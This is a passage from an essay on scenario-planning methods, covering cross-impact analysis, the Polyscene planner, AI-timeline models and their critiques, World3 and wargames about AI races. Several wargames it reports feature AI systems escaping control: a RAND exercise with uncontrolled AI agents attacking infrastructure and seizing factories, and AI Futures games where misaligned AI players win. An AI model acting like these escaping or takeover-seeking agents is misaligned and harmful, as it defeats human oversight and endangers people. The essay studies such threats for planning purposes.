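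A stronger objection is that cross-impact analysis without probabilities can understate risk. Derek Bunn and co-authors argue in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) that such versions are unsuitable for estimating the risk of a disaster, where an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of the consistent combinations occurs, with no risk of disaster, and a 40% chance that one of the discarded combinations occurs, with a 10% risk of disaster. The true risk is 4%, but a planner who looks only at the consistent combinations will estimate it as zero. Bunn and co-authors propose a version that accepts several kinds of probability statement about the drivers and how they depend on one another.

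### Generating the events as well

Morphological tables and cross-impact matrices do not show how the world reaches a combination. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, produces a sequence of events for each combination. It uses automated planning, a branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Instead of a goal, Polyscene has a limit on the number of events, which Abdelwahed and colleagues call the budget.

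The analyst writes down the starting situation, the events that could happen, what each one requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The program then searches the possible sequences and applies several rules:

- The story must not contradict itself.
- Actors must have a reason for what they do.
- Events must connect to one another.
- Something the organisation cares about must change.
- The outcome must differ from what the organisation expects.

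The method returns one story for each combination of final driver states it can reach, so two routes to the same combination count as one story.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. With at most three events, the program returns two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows.

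These rules can express conditions that pairwise scores cannot. The embargo requires both a united cartel and an earlier American resupply, and the resupply requires a war. But a budget of three events lets only one of the two drivers change. A story can include a war or a split cartel, but both together need four events: the outbreak, the split, the resupply and the growth. Limiting the length of a story therefore also limits how many things can change at once, whether a program or a person writes it.

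The larger test covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not be at war, which gives 2¹⁵ (32,768) combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues defined 65 types of action, from public statements to attacks, and used mainly news data to set the starting situation on 1 January 2021. With a budget of five events, the program returned eight narratives, which put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three of those pairs had fought by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) had not fought, and neither had any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

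If three wars fell at random among 15 pairs, the chance that all three would be among a given five is 10 in 455, or about 2%. The result is less impressive than that, because most people following the news in 2021 would have named the same three pairs among the most dangerous. Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the rules after the wars, although they used 2020 data to set the thresholds for reading the news. They present the case as an illustration, not an independent test.

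The routes were less accurate than the outcomes. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for help against Russia, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. The program keeps the first story it finds for each outcome, which is not necessarily the most likely one.

The war in Ukraine and Iran's wars with Israel and the United States were all under way in June 2025. The eight outcomes the program finds with five events include only one of these overlaps, between Iran's two wars. Each war requires troops to mobilise and then strike, and a threat beforehand if the two countries are not already hostile, so five events are too few for most pairs of wars. With seven events, the program finds 11 outcomes. One combines the war in Ukraine with the war between Iran and the United States, but none contains all three wars.

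A second case concerns how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. For the Suez Canal, one of the program's three outcomes was that ships sail around Africa, as container lines did after attacks on ships in the Red Sea began in December 2023. The program reached that outcome by a different cause, a blockage that the authorities later cleared. It did not include the production stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials were late.

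A production line stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, and these six events already exceed the limit of five. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could produce a stopped line, but the program finds only the same three outcomes with limits of six and seven. It also counts each late delivery as one event however long the delay lasts, although the length of the detour was a large part of the problem.

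Some events are missing because nobody wrote them into the rules. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail from January 2024. The program could not produce this change, because its rules contain no railway. In the Shell example, if the analyst forgot to record that the cartel wanted an embargo, the program would reject the embargo as an action without a motive, and the set would omit the most important event of 1973. A workshop also misses drivers that no participant thinks of. Polyscene at least keeps a written record of what it covered, so an outsider can find the gap, and an analyst can add the railway and run the search again.

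Other programs rank futures. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor uses experts' estimates of likelihood to score chains of events, keeps the highest-scoring chains and groups similar ones into scenarios. Polyscene treats all its stories alike, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one. But this means it can't help a government with money to prepare for only two of the eight conflict outcomes choose which two.

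### Stories drafted by language models

A language model can write a scenario without a matrix or a list of rules. Researchers have used such models in group exercises about the future and to generate driving situations for testing autonomous cars. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that the resulting stories read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible. They did not test this themselves but rely on studies from 2024 and 2025, one of which calls language models incoherent storytellers. Models have improved so much since then that those results may no longer hold.

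Better models would not fully solve this problem, because a draft could be free of contradictions and still follow only one cause. Its fluency would make it more convincing, for the reasons Tversky and Kahneman gave. Readers also could not tell from the finished story which other combinations, if any, the model had considered.

Polyscene's lists of events do not read as prose, so planners could use the program to fix the events and their order, and a language model to write them up. Someone would then have to check that the model had not added causes the search had never tested, such as a leader's ambition or a lucky discovery. Planners could also ask a model to fill in the 750 scores for GO-Science's drivers, which would take much less time than a workshop. The scores would still be judgements, and experts would need to compare them with their own before relying on the combinations that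 passed.

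## What quantitative models capture and what they hold fixed

A cross-impact matrix records how strongly each driver pushes the others, but the analyst then simply adds up the pushes. With an equation, a modeller can state how the effect of one driver changes with the state of another. Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function for this. For two inputs, A and B, that count equally, it is:

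output = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they replace each other perfectly and output is their average. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either one limits output. Suppose A is the amount of programming that AI does, B is the computing power available for experiments, output is the pace of AI research, and ρ is −1.

| | Computing power = 1 | Computing power = 10 |
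|---|---|---|
| AI programming = 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| AI programming = 10 | 1.8 | 10 |

At ρ = −1, research behaves like a job whose time is split equally between programming and computing. Ten times as much programming cuts the programming time to a tenth but leaves the computing time unchanged, so output rises to only about 1.8 times its original level (1 ÷ 0.55). Unlimited programming would only double output. Ten times as much of both raises it tenfold. The extra programming therefore adds about 0.8 times the original output when computing power is scarce and about 8.2 times when it is plentiful.

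A storyteller can write that AI research needs both programmers and chips without specifying how well one substitutes for the other, but a modeller has to specify this by choosing a value for ρ. The model's result depends on that value. If ρ were 0.5, ten times as much programming with the same number of chips would multiply output by about 4.3.

### From computing power to the whole economy

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model of how AI could speed up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by Kokotajlo's team, describes it. Davidson used the human brain as a guide to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI that can do everything people do. He also estimated how much less would be needed to train one that can do 20% of the tasks in AI research. In the model, as AI takes over more of these tasks, research effort grows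 and software becomes more efficient, so the same chips can train a more capable AI, which takes over more tasks.

With Davidson's settings, the model put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, extended the loop to the whole economy in *GATE* (2025). Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and let more copies work on each one. Output rises, and part of it pays for the next round of investment. The user chooses settings such as how much computing power full automation needs, how fast research gets harder, and how much it costs to expand chip production quickly. The model then calculates world output, consumption, investment,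 the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI does.

Epoch AI uses the production function above to combine the tasks and allows only negative values of ρ, so the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. Suppose ρ is −1 and AI supplies unlimited labour for 90% of tasks. If the workers it replaces never find other work, the economy's total labour input can rise to at most 10 times its original level. If they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, the limit is 100 times. Output grows less, since production also needs buildings, machines and land. The effect of automation thus depends on whether workers can change jobs. A user can run both cases but nothing in between, though real workers would need time to retrain.

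Epoch AI lists many limitations of its model. The model includes no technical progress outside AI, which makes growth look too slow, and by default it lets workers change jobs instantly, which makes growth look too fast. It also leaves out shortages of training data. Because there are errors in both directions, a user cannot tell whether the final figure is too high or too low.

In GATE, a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise a typical household's consumption. The model has no rival companies, so it cannot represent a race between them. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go and lets it learn as AI improves, but Epoch AI still assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Epoch AI stresses that the results are not its forecasts. According to Kokotajlo's team, AGI arrives in 2034 in GATE with median settings.

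### The growth curve behind AI 2027

The AI 2027 team built a narrower model to forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, which it calls the time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025.

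The team gave substantial weight to a curve in which the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Endless doublings then take a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that the starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so an AI that could handle only a nanosecond's work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could handle 15 minutes' work.

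Titotal also thought the model had too many parameters for the data. METR had 11 data points, while titotal counted six parameters in a simplified form of the curve, nine in the full form, and about five more in the team's second version. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to the same points. Both curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

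When run backwards, the model also implied that research in 2022 was slower than it would have been without AI, which contradicted the team's own estimates.

The team replied in late 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that the backward run had revealed a bug, and fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together, all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Eli Lifland's settings, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

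They defended the shape of the curve. They argued that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. For instance, if the horizon started at 7.5 minutes, the first doubling would take 5 months and the curve would reach infinity after 50 months instead of 45. They also argued that the horizon must eventually become infinite. METR measures tasks by the time people need, so if an AI beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon has no upper limit.

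That argument supports the horizon becoming infinite at some point, but not an acceleration that starts now. Lifland himself guessed that doublings would become substantially easier once tasks took weeks or months, and he acknowledged that, if so, the curve rose too fast at short horizons.

The team agreed that models with fewer parameters are better, other things being equal, but argued that if they left out an influence they thought important, they would have to adjust the result by intuition, and readers could not check the adjustment. The bug supports this argument, since titotal could find the nine-month error because the team had published its code, and nobody could have found such an error in a paragraph of AI 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also recommends that independent groups stress-test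 influential models. Titotal's curve-fitting is still a good reason to distrust any single date, because a model can be free of bugs and use the wrong curve.

### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the team published a new model with three stages. AI first takes over all coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself until it far exceeds people at nearly everything. The model includes research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and the computing power that experiments need, which limits the benefit of faster coding.

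With median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding was fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that research gets harder as it advances. Slower growth in chips and staff, the computing power for experiments, and new estimates of other parameters each added about a year. Two of these changes added influences that the team had left out, so omissions had affected the forecast more than any wrong number.

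After AI automates research, the pace of progress depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, if only taste improved, each doubling would typically take 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 3 years at 0.7 and about 26 at 1.2. In 38% of the new model's runs, though, the doublings got faster. The team says that data support only some of the settings and the rest are intuitive guesses.

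### The forecasts after November 2026

The team has since moved its dates earlier three times. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team added two other ways to set the threshold for automated coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, is how much AI speeds up programmers. The team added them because nobody knew which time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

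The largest change followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks reading internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

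*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of AI 2027. That figure is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is an acceleration of 1.9 minus 1. The same calculation gives 1.08 if the true acceleration was 1.1 and 2.5 if it was 2.9, so the conclusion depends heavily on how METR measured difficulty.

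Making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In a production function with equal shares and ρ = −1, employees would have to become about 5.7 times as productive to speed up progress that much without extra computing power.

All the authors of the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

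| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that programmers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

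Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The last method has a further weakness, because its February date comes from runs that were very unlikely under its model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, had given under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If the speed-up had a cause that the model leaves out, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

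In July 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) raised its estimate of AI progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. The increase also came from an unexpected combination, with AI behind the scenario on measures of ability but, a few months later, ahead of it on how much AI speeds up research. The team's equation linking the two was apparently wrong.

Other people have also changed their forecast dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

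### What the AI models hold fixed

| Model | War | Regulation | Public reaction | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| GATE | Left out | Users can cap training runs or tax hardware, but laws do not respond to events | Left out | Left out |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Left out, though forecasters adjusted the result for geopolitics | Left out | Left out | Left out |
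| AI Futures Model | Left out, except as slower growth in chips that a user chooses in advance | Left out, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown | Left out | Left out |

The equations used to produce the dates in AI 2027 include neither the warning signs about Agent-4 nor how close behind DeepCent is. In all four models, a more capable AI does more work, but no variable represents whether that is the work its developers wanted.

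The most important assumption that the November forecasts hold fixed is that there will be no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they hope their forecast will help bring about such a slowdown. Faster progress may also make governments more likely to step in. Estimating the overall chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how well it would work, and the model estimates neither.

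### World3

The best-known attempt to model many linked changes is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. World3 uses about 150 equations to link population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources.

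In the standard run, as resources become harder to extract, industry spends more of its capital on getting them and has less left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, followed by food and then population, during the 21st century. With twice the resources, industry grows for longer, but pollution rises until it damages farming and shortens lives. The collapse still happens, from a different cause, and a planner who studied resources alone would miss that the effect of extra resources depends on whether anyone controls pollution.

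In 1973, critics at the University of Sussex objected that the MIT team had tested new technology in its World3 model mostly as one-off improvements. When the critics added steady technical progress in finding resources, recycling them and controlling pollution, the projected collapse was postponed indefinitely. World3 included many interactions, but its main result depended on technical progress, which the modellers had largely held fixed.

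In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared data from recent decades with four World3 scenarios. Two fitted best, one with doubled resources that ends in collapse and one with very rapid technical progress that ends in a milder decline. The good fit is evidence that the model's growth phase is about right. But the scenarios had barely diverged by 2020, so the fit is little evidence about the causal links that are supposed to end growth. Forecasts from models of AI development have the same weakness, since many different curves fit the past data and only later data can distinguish them.

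### Testing stories with models

Modellers can also use equations to check a story. In 2014, Evelina Trutnevyte and colleagues did this with Central Co-ordination, a storyline about Britain's electricity system up to 2050 in which the government takes the lead in cutting emissions. They turned the story into a common set of targets, ran these through six models of the power system, and used two methods to appraise the results. The models covered different aspects of the system, such as hourly demand, the network and costs.

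Many of the story's targets did not hold up. It relied too much on energy saving, wave and tidal power, and carbon capture, and too little on nuclear power, cables to Europe and back-up power stations. Matching supply to demand at every moment was also harder than expected. This difficulty comes from an interaction, because each extra wind farm is less useful if the others produce power at the same times and nobody can store it. A year-by-year description can easily miss a shortage that lasts one windless evening.

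Trutnevyte and colleagues still wanted the story, because the models could not represent who governs the energy system or what the main actors choose. They recommended going back and forth between the story and the models. This takes more work than the usual practice of giving modellers a finished story, but it lets the modellers tell the writers which parts to change.

### Searching for the combinations that break a plan

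Titotal advised looking for plans that work under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on a date. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND had developed a method for this, robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a plan by running a model thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions. They mark the runs in which the plan fails, and a computer looks for a few conditions that most of the failures share. The planners then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

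Suppose a government tests a retraining scheme in 1,000 model runs and it fails in 200. A computer search identifies 200 runs in which AI spreads quickly and workers rarely move to another region, and the scheme fails in 160 of them. This combination accounts for 80% of all the failures, though either condition need not be dangerous alone. The planners didn't have to guess the interaction in advance, and they can now write a story about it.

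In a later study, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the water plan of an agency in southern California. The plan performed poorly mainly when rainfall declined, imported supplies shrank more than expected, and less water seeped into the ground, all at the same time. A workshop that chose two of these changes as the axes of a grid would have left out the third.

Nobody has to agree on probabilities before starting, which avoids much of the dispute between the workshop planners and their critics. Afterwards, the planners do need some idea of how likely a dangerous combination is, to decide whether it is worth preparing for. The search also covers only the model's own variables. An analyst who ran GATE a million times would never find that a plan fails because of a war or a public revolt against automation.

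Public anger could be added to such a model with three equations, linking unemployment to protest, protest to new laws, and those laws to investment in AI, each with a number for its strength. Few data exist for any of these links, so modellers tend to leave them out. Jay Forrester, whose earlier world model was the basis for World3, argued that leaving out a link is the same as giving it a strength of zero, which is probably the only value known to be wrong. The writer of a story can include the links without knowing their strength. Readers then know that the links exist, but not whether they are strong enough to change the outcome.

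## Wargames and role-play

Modellers find it hard to write an equation for how a government would respond to a rival's breakthrough in AI, but people can act out the response. In a wargame, each player or team pursues the aims of one actor. A single author writing the same events has to imagine every side's reactions while knowing what all of them intend. Players do not know one another's intentions, so they can bluff, guess wrongly and surprise one another.

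### One game from start to finish

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe the version they ran from 2020 to 2024. It usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

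Each team starts with a budget, a capacity for AI research, and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The world starts with a stability score of 7 out of 10. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund. A team can try anything it can describe, from recruiting foreign researchers to blockading Taiwan, but with only two actions per turn it has to neglect something.

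The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and they can keep some secret. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, then uses the scores, dice and personal judgement to work out the results for everyone together. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the umpire may require a dice roll that represents opposition in Congress.

Research moves the teams up a prepared "technology tree", and each level brings new products and new problems. The top level is radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll decides whether a finished system is safe. If several teams finish one, each team rolls, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system independently has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64% with two systems and 51% with three. One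 team's work on safety therefore achieves less when more rivals finish.

Games like this normally end with a debrief, in which players explain their decisions and learn what the other teams did in secret.

### Forecasting real conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether people who act out a conflict predict its outcome better than people who think about it. He used six real disputes and combined new experiments with earlier ones by J. Scott Armstrong. Each student in the role-plays read one role and a short description of the dispute, then met the other parties and argued for 30 to 90 minutes. Green counted each group's decision as a forecast. Other students and 21 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, read the same description and picked the most likely decision from a list.

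The role-players' decisions matched the actual decision 64% of the time. The game theorists predicted it correctly 37% of the time and the other students 28%, while random choice would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists beat the role-players (84% against 76%) on only one dispute, about a drug company's policy on one of its medicines. All the role-players played members of the company's board, and nobody played the consumers. One case is weak evidence, but role-play lost its advantage where the players had no opposing side to react to.

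Two commentaries on this work suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of the types that game theorists had tried to forecast, and dropped the drug dispute because its parties did not interact. The table gives the share of forecasts that matched the real decision.

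| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay claim | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's decision on new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
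| One employee's dispute over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players did better than the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time, but when Green took the most common result from the groups that played each conflict, it was right for seven of the eight. The game theorists' most common answer was right for three. People at talks on the subject had expected the opposite, with median guesses that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%.

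The game theorists' forecasts may not have been a fair test of game theory. Green wrote to 558 people for the first study, and only 21 completed any of the forecasts. They were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Some of those who refused said that game theory was the wrong tool for predicting what particular people would do. Green acknowledges that there is no evidence the participants built formal models, so the experiments compared role-play with game theorists' judgement. But participants who had more experience or spent longer did no better.

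For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. Someone forecasting a live dispute has no guarantee that the eventual decision is on the list, and would probably score lower. Lists made in hindsight should have raised all three groups' scores, so they are a better reason to doubt the 62% than to doubt the ranking.

Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the biases in the design favoured game theory, though much of the role-play data came from Armstrong's own experiments. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied that the other commentators' concerns did not threaten the conclusion. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more convincing than either reply.

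*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) asked participants to think about how each party would see a conflict before forecasting its outcome. The participants included 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year students. Considering each party's view did not make their forecasts more accurate, but groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. A scenario writer who asks what China would do next is thinking about a role rather than acting it out, which was the less accurate method.

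Each of these conflicts had a few parties and ended in one decision. A game about AI involves many decisions over several years and a technology that does not yet exist, so nobody should expect its predictions to be right 60% of the time.

### Forty-three AI races

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which took almost 200 hours. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Often one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, which made the research lead much less valuable because the rival could steal the results as late as the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

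Players agreed to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI in only a few games, and usually at least one party cheated. Every second turn, the umpire rolled dice to decide who would govern the United States, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often broke earlier agreements. Players portrayed the new president very differently, so a treaty's effect depended partly on the election and partly on how one player acted the role.

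In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

No team that had reached the top of the technology tree delayed using its system because of safety concerns, although the umpire offered that choice in almost every game. Teams did sometimes pause before reaching that level, and those games often ended better. If 40 independent games produce no delays, the true rate is probably below about 7%. But that is the rate for this game, which has winners and ends the same day. Players have no later years in which to benefit from waiting, whereas a real company might.

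The facilitators relied heavily on memory. After each game they could fill in a form that described the main events and rated the presence of eleven themes, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators their own forms to reread. Each facilitator then separately listed what policymakers should know, what had recurred in play, and how their own views had changed. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three grouped and discussed their answers.

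Writing the lists separately made it harder for one person to steer the others, but the three had exchanged lessons for years. They also helped design the game, umpired it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have biased both the games and the conclusions. They mostly describe patterns as occurring in "most" or "a few" games, without giving counts.

Some of the patterns came partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments regulated them or prepared in advance. When government teams fell behind, this showed that players rarely took the chance to prepare, but not that real governments would be as slow.

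The players also portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. Facilitators ran 21 of the games in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, and many players were more comfortable in Western roles. The portrayal is evidence of what Westerners interested in AI expect Chinese leaders to do.

### A crisis with one side at the table

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, officials and analysts work through a single crisis in two hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 11 to 14 players in each run act as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

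The game opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions, and some groups work backwards to identify what might have prevented the crisis.

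In all four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so the players looked for measures that would help in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted the government to be able to trace AI attacks much faster.

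This interaction is useful, but the players found it by reasoning. Nobody played China, the AI or the companies whose machines had been taken over, so the committee had to imagine how they would react. Green's role-players had no advantage when their opponents were absent. RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, and the players' first recommendations did not change the attack's source or its spread.

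Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. The players' experience may matter less than the missing opponents, since Green's role-players were mostly students.

Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which questions officials would ask, and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had, rather than to predict a crisis. Every group faces the same fixed crisis, so the researchers can compare their answers. They kept the exercise short so that many different groups could play it, and plan to look for trends once they have enough runs.

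### How the opening affects the ending

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, about 25 of which informed AI 2027, players take the parts of governments, AI companies, AI safety advocates and the AI itself. The person playing the AI draws its goals from a range of possibilities, only some of which match what people want.

One player has described two of these games with different opening assumptions. In one, the American government was more alarmed about AI and more competent than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was alarmed and competent, while the other players tried to behave as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

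The player attributed the difference to the two countries' bargaining positions. If talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race, so China was glad to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China had less computing power and less influence, and could not persuade even Brazil to support its proposal. The effect of a government's alarm therefore depended on how much computing power that government controlled.

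One game of each kind is weak evidence for this. If the AI's goals differed between the games, that could explain some of the difference. The game with the alarmed Chinese government also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The games did not cover the cases where both governments are alarmed or where neither is, so readers cannot tell how much one government's attitude changes the effect of the other's.

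In the same game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Few writers would have planned this interaction. If the world has as many AI chips as Taiwan makes in 50 months, one month's production adds 2% to the total. After an attack that destroys three-quarters of the chips, it adds 8% to what is left, so by that measure control of the factories is worth four times as much.

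### What games leave out

A dozen people can represent only a few of the actors who matter. In Intelligence Rising, start-ups appear only as outside shocks, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that smaller companies turned out to lead much of the development of AI. They defend the small cast with evidence from early trials, in which teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had few options and rarely affected the outcome. This defence is reasonable for a game about a race but weaker for one about the effects of AI on society, because voters and workers might change what governments are willing to do. In RAND's exercise, no one represented the public, and players discussed its reaction in only two of the four runs.

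One reader objected that the AI Futures game had only a few AI factions, whereas real companies may run millions of AIs with different instructions. A participant replied that in the game the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the rest could cause trouble but not decide the outcome. This reply depends on the assumption that computing power will stay concentrated.

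Technology is usually the umpire's responsibility. Players in Intelligence Rising choose which research to fund, but the designers decided in advance what each level of the tree makes possible. They made AI advance faster than their median estimates, to show players that progress could be quicker than expected and to keep the political situation familiar. Real progress was then closer to the game's pace than they had thought likely. RAND's players assume that technology and world politics are much as they are today, except for changes specified in the scenario. In both cases, players can explore how people respond to a given technology, but they learn little about how those responses would change what researchers discover.

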